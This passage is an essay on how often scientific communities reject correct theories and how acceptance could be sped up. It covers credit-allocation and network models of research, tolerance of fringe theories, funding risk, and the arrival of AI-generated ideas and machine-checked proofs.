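He found three. The Soviet government imposed Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity and dismissed or arrested geneticists. Freudian psychoanalysis dominated psychiatry from about 1930 to 1980. And many psychologists in the middle of the century accepted a strong form of behaviourism, which denied that thoughts and feelings exist or matter. Alexander guessed that there are about fifty fields of comparable importance, each with room for about five fundamental theories in a century:

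3 ÷ (50 × 5) = 0.012

That is a failure rate of 1.2%. He strongly suspected three more cases that scientists hadn't yet recognised, which would raise the rate to 2.4%, and allowed for another three that he had missed, which would raise it to 3.6%.

The total of 250 theories is a guess. With two fundamental theories per field instead of five, the three failures would be 3% of the total. Two of the three come from psychology and psychiatry, which, as a reader pointed out, Alexander knows particularly well, so specialists in other fields might well have added others. The resistance to continental drift is a borderline case, because the theory was well known and correct in outline, but many of its supporters were geologists. The count is still a useful correction to popular lists of ridiculed geniuses, since even if he missed nine failures out of ten, the rate among 250 theories would be only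 12%.

The third condition has the largest effect because it excludes every case in which scientists accepted the best theory available and later found a better one, which is how most overturned theories fall. Alexander says Newton's theory of gravity doesn't count as a failure, although Lyons lists Newtonian mechanics among successful but false theories. Someone deciding whether to act on current scientific consensus is asking something closer to Alexander's question, and can be fairly confident. Whether physicists in 2200 will still believe in quarks is closer to Laudan's question, and nobody has a good estimate for that.

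## Whether correct theories could be accepted sooner

Scientists could have avoided some of the delays in accepting correct theories. British physicists had magnetic evidence from land that the continents move, but most geologists did not take it seriously for about ten years. American surgeons spent much of a decade resisting the trial that ended routine radical mastectomy. Fields could shorten such delays by judging existing evidence better or by running the next test sooner.

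### Reaching the answer before the community does

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claims in the 2008 essay *Faster Than Science* that someone who reasons carefully about existing evidence can find the right theory before the scientific community does. The argument depends on how many possible answers a question has. Suppose the right answer is one of the roughly 4.3 billion equations that 32 bits can specify, all equally probable initially. Raising the right one to a probability of 10% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 480 million. Raising it from 10% to 90% takes a further ratio of 81, because the odds rise from 1:9 to 9:1.

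A scientist who thinks the right equation is worth testing has already done most of the work of finding it. Yudkowsky concludes that scientists often rationally know something before their community has confirmed it.

Yudkowsky's arithmetic is right, but it doesn't justify accepting a theory sooner. The last factor of 81 is a small part of the total evidence, yet it separates a theory worth testing from one worth relying on. A theory with a probability of 10% falls below the adoption threshold unless a mistake would do very little harm. Scientists also rarely start from 4.3 billion equations, since their predecessors have ruled out nearly all of them. If ten candidates remain and ten scientists each back a different one, one of the ten will be right without having known more than the others, and will later seem to have recognized the truth early.

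Any method for identifying correct theories before most scientists accept them should be judged on its failures as well as its successes. Le Verrier correctly inferred the existence of Neptune, then used the same reasoning to infer Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. In a fair test, people would write down a probability for every theory they consider, before the evidence arrives. If their probabilities are well calibrated, about 80% of the theories they rate at 80% will turn out right.

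Psychologists who bet on whether published experiments would replicate were right more often than not, so informed people can evidently predict some results before the data arrive. But the psychologists expected too many of the experiments to replicate, and judging published experiments is easier than judging new theories.

Yudkowsky's own main example, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, can't yet be counted as a hit or a miss, because physicists still disagree about it. In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a combination of several states, but anyone who measures it sees only one. Many physicists suppose that measurement collapses the combination to a single outcome. In the many-worlds interpretation there is no collapse, and every outcome happens in a separate branch of the world. Yudkowsky thinks collapse never deserved serious consideration, and that some physicists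 accept many-worlds only once enough colleagues have done so. A reader replied that Hugh Everett's original version was unsatisfying, and that many-worlds became more attractive only when physicists developed the theory of decoherence, which helps to explain why we don't notice the other branches.

### Spreading scientists across rival theories

Even if no individual scientist can reliably tell which theory is correct, a community can make sure that someone is working on it. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens studied how the rewards of science affect the way scientists divide their work among competing theories.

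Suppose six scientists can work on either of two rival theories, exactly one of which is right. Theory A has a 70% chance of being right and theory B has 30%. Each scientist who works on the right theory has a 50% chance of finding the decisive evidence. If a scientists work on A and b work on B, the chance that somebody finds it is

0.7 × (1 − 0.5ᵃ) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ᵇ)

The table also gives each scientist's chance of getting the credit, if one of those who find the evidence gets all of it.

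| Working on A | Working on B | Chance of success | Chance of credit, each on A | Chance of credit, each on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 69% | 11% | – |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 14% | 15% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 3 | 88% | 20% | 9% |

If all six scientists worked on the more probable theory, the group would have a 69% chance of success and each scientist an 11% chance of credit. A scientist who wants credit would do better to work alone on B, where the chance is 15%. A second scientist would have no reason to switch, because switching would lower their chance of credit from 14% to 11%. The desire for credit thus raises the group's chance of success to 83%, but a second person on B would raise it to 88%.

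The philosopher Kevin Zollman reports in his 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that Kitcher and Strevens both concluded that the present way of assigning credit serves science best. In this example, that system helps a good deal but leaves the less probable theory slightly neglected.

Sharing results can make such neglect worse, according to an economic model in *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022). Suppose a new method has a 30% chance of being good, and a good method succeeds in half its trials. A success is worth 1, a failure is worth −0.22, and the old method is worth 0. The first trial loses 0.037 on average, but it has a 15% chance of succeeding, which would prove the method good and make a later trial worth 0.39 on average.

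A scientist working alone, with time for two trials, should try the method, because doing so is worth 0.15 × 0.39 − 0.037, or about 0.02. If a colleague is already trying it and will share the result, the scientist waits, because waiting is worth 0.059 and trying it too is worth only 0.051. The two would gain more in total if both tried it, about 0.10 instead of 0.08.

### When sharing results ends research too soon

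Scientists can also abandon a good theory because they share results promptly and reason correctly from them. Zollman gives the example of four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one whose success rate they already know. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses whichever treatment seems better to them, so only the last two produce evidence about the new one.

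Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both researchers get mildly discouraging results, each with a probability of 0.4 if it is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When all four learn of both results, the most optimistic researcher's odds become

(0.66 ÷ 0.34) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6)² ≈ 0.86

which is a probability of 0.46. Everyone now prefers the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again and the group never discovers its mistake. This happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the optimist had seen only one of the results, the probability would have been about 0.56, and the tests would have continued. Akerlof and Michaillat's model needs biased judges to keep a false theory in place, whereas Zollman's needs only bad luck.

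Zollman then simulated small groups of researchers, varying who saw whose results and running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups in which everyone saw all the results settled fastest but were the least likely to settle on the better treatment. The most reliable of the three main arrangements was a ring, in which each researcher saw only two neighbours' results. When only one researcher was still using the better treatment, a group that shared all its results was almost three times as likely to lose that last user in the next round as a group with few connections. If the new treatment was worse, every group eventually found out, because the people using it kept producing evidence against it.

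Later work has considerably narrowed the conditions under which this result holds. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) pointed out that Zollman had made the two treatments almost identical, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. In groups of six, with each researcher treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage fell to about two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 53%. The ring also helped larger groups less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group settled on the better treatment 99.12% of the time and took about 20 rounds, while the ring always settled on it but took about 1,977 rounds.

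The results of other models also depend on their settings. The simulations in *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), in which researchers' contacts change over time, were sensitive to the choice of parameters. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that sparse networks do better when people copy the most successful member, while well-connected networks do better when people follow the majority. According to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of such research, dense networks are best for easy problems and sparser ones for hard problems. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, likewise concludes that a variety of approaches helps only with difficult problems, and that preserving it slows agreement. Laboratory experiments give these findings some support, since volunteers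 searching for good solutions sometimes do better when they see less of one another's work.

The standard historical example of Zollman's effect is doubtful. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but he used a stain unsuitable for the bacteria that cause ulcers. Many writers, including Zollman, claimed that researchers ignored the correct explanation of ulcers for thirty years because Palmer's result was widely accepted.

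In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked whether researchers had been pursuing the bacterial theory before Palmer. Of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. Researchers had apparently already dropped the theory, partly because earlier studies had blamed the wrong microbes and nobody could repeat their results. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example of a mistaken result holding back a correct theory. They add that when a mistaken result spreads widely, more people can notice the mistake.

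Scientists therefore have little reason to hide results from one another. Rosenstock and colleagues found that gathering more data or adding researchers made a group more accurate without slowing it nearly as much as hiding results would. They also recommend that some people test options they don't currently favour. In Zollman's example, assigning one researcher to keep testing the new treatment would have been enough to continue producing evidence about it.

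### Tolerating theories on the fringe

Anyone who tests an unpopular theory needs colleagues who will tolerate it. The philosopher Laura Gradowski argues in *Fringe Theories* (2024) that scientists should be much more tolerant of theories that most professionals don't take seriously. Gradowski uses "tolerance" to mean letting people pursue a theory without interference, which doesn't require believing it.

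Gradowski's evidence is a list of fringe theories that scientists later accepted. Sailors reported glowing "milky seas" 235 times between 1915 and 1993, and scientists routinely called the reports hallucinations until 2005, when researchers confirmed a sighting from old satellite images. Fifteen journals rejected Lynn Margulis's paper on endosymbiosis, the theory that some parts of complex cells descend from bacteria that once lived independently. In 1859 Alexander von Middendorff suggested that birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field, and the biologist August Weismann later dismissed the idea as absurd. In 1966 Wolfgang Wiltschko and Friedrich Merkel showed that robins change direction when magnetic coils alter the field around them.

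The list contains only successes, so we can't use it to estimate how often tolerance helps. The bird example is also weaker than it looks, because researchers tested the idea in several experiments from the 1920s on, including attaching magnets to carrier pigeons, and found no effect. Poor tests probably contributed at least as much to the delay as ridicule did.

One objection to tolerating fringe theories is that scientists have limited time and very few of these theories succeed. Gradowski answers that fringe researchers mostly fund their own work, and that tolerance would save the effort scientists now spend on debunking. Gradowski also thinks we can learn little from the failures, because most fringe theories never get a fair hearing. This last point is a good reply for untested theories, but not for homeopathy, which has had many trials.

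Leaving fringe researchers alone takes little effort, but Gradowski also wants scientists to work out the most charitable version of each theory. If one fringe theory in 10,000 were right and each took a day to work out, finding the right one would take about forty working years. Scientists could reasonably start with theories they can test with existing data, as they tested the sailors' reports with the satellite images.

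People can also go from tolerating a theory to acting on it. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki took seriously the claim that no virus causes AIDS and was slow to provide antiretroviral drugs. Gradowski cites an estimate that the drugs might have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. Letting a few researchers study that claim would have done far less harm than basing health policy on it.

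### Who can afford to be wrong

A scientist who spends years on an improbable theory will probably have nothing to show for it. In *Risky Business*, the science journalist George Musser (2026) reports how the biologist Carl Bergstrom and the statistician Kevin Gross explain the resulting caution. Funding agencies judge projects before anyone has done the work, so they favour those likely to succeed. Scientists judge one another by their output, so they choose projects that will produce papers. Bergstrom mentions a document in which the European Research Council boasted that 80% of the projects in a programme for high-risk research had produced major advances. If the projects had been very risky, most should have failed.

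A funder can take such risks more easily than a scientist because it can spread them across many projects. Suppose each project has a one in ten chance of success and takes five years. A scientist who completes seven in a career has a 48% chance of never succeeding (0.9⁷). A funder that backs 100 can expect about ten successes and has about a 0.003% chance of none.

Funding many projects works only if they can fail independently. A funder that had backed 100 explanations of the 750 GeV bump at the Large Hadron Collider would have had no successes, because the bump was a statistical fluctuation. A funder would need to choose projects that rest on different assumptions, including some that its own reviewers think are wrong.

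Bergstrom wants agencies to fund people, let them follow their interests and evaluate the work afterwards. This would remove the bias towards proposals that look safe, but scientists will still avoid risks if they expect the later evaluation to punish failure. Job security may help. Dashun Wang and colleagues tracked about 13,000 American faculty members and found that their output rose until they got tenure. Afterwards, those in fields such as mathematics and economics published less because they had branched out into new subjects.

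Branching out also has a drawback. In another study by Wang's group, just over 7% of papers by specialists in a field were among the most-cited 5%, compared with 2% of papers by newcomers. The group attributes this mainly to the difficulty of learning a new field rather than to hostility towards outsiders. Citations measure attention, so the study doesn't show whether the newcomers were wrong more often.

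### When new theories cost almost nothing

In the March 2026 interview, Terence Tao told Patel that AI lets people produce ideas with almost no effort, and that the bottleneck is now checking them. He said scientists can reach a consensus on a single paper within a few years, but not on a thousand new papers a day. Many journals already report a flood of AI-generated submissions.

Making ideas easier to produce could even delay the acceptance of correct ones. In the earlier example, where one candidate theory in 20 was true, a theory that had passed two tests had a 0.84 chance of being true. If AI adds so many false candidates that only one in 2,000 is true, that chance falls to about 0.05, and a theory must pass four tests to get back above 0.8. To prevent this, AI systems would have to become as good at discarding bad ideas as at producing them.

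Mathematicians are in a better position because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, however strange the proof or its author. In March, Patel asked Tao what people would learn if an AI used Lean to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. By November, AI had helped to prove the hypothesis.

A month earlier, as The New York Times (2026) reported in "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science", OpenAI's AI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which says that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Computer scientists had used this hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have lost their support. But they could be sure of the refutation almost at once. It came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according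 to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) in "The Exponential Time Refutation".

In most sciences, no program can remove the need to wait for data. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a prediction follows from a theory's assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. Small drug companies that use AI still do no better than similar companies that don't once they test whether a drug works in patients. Surgeons had to follow patients for years to learn whether women survive as long after a smaller operation.

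AI could save more time where the evidence exists but too few people have looked at it. A system given everything published by the late 1950s might have shown geologists that the magnetic evidence from land already favoured moving continents. It could not have identified the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor until ships had surveyed them.
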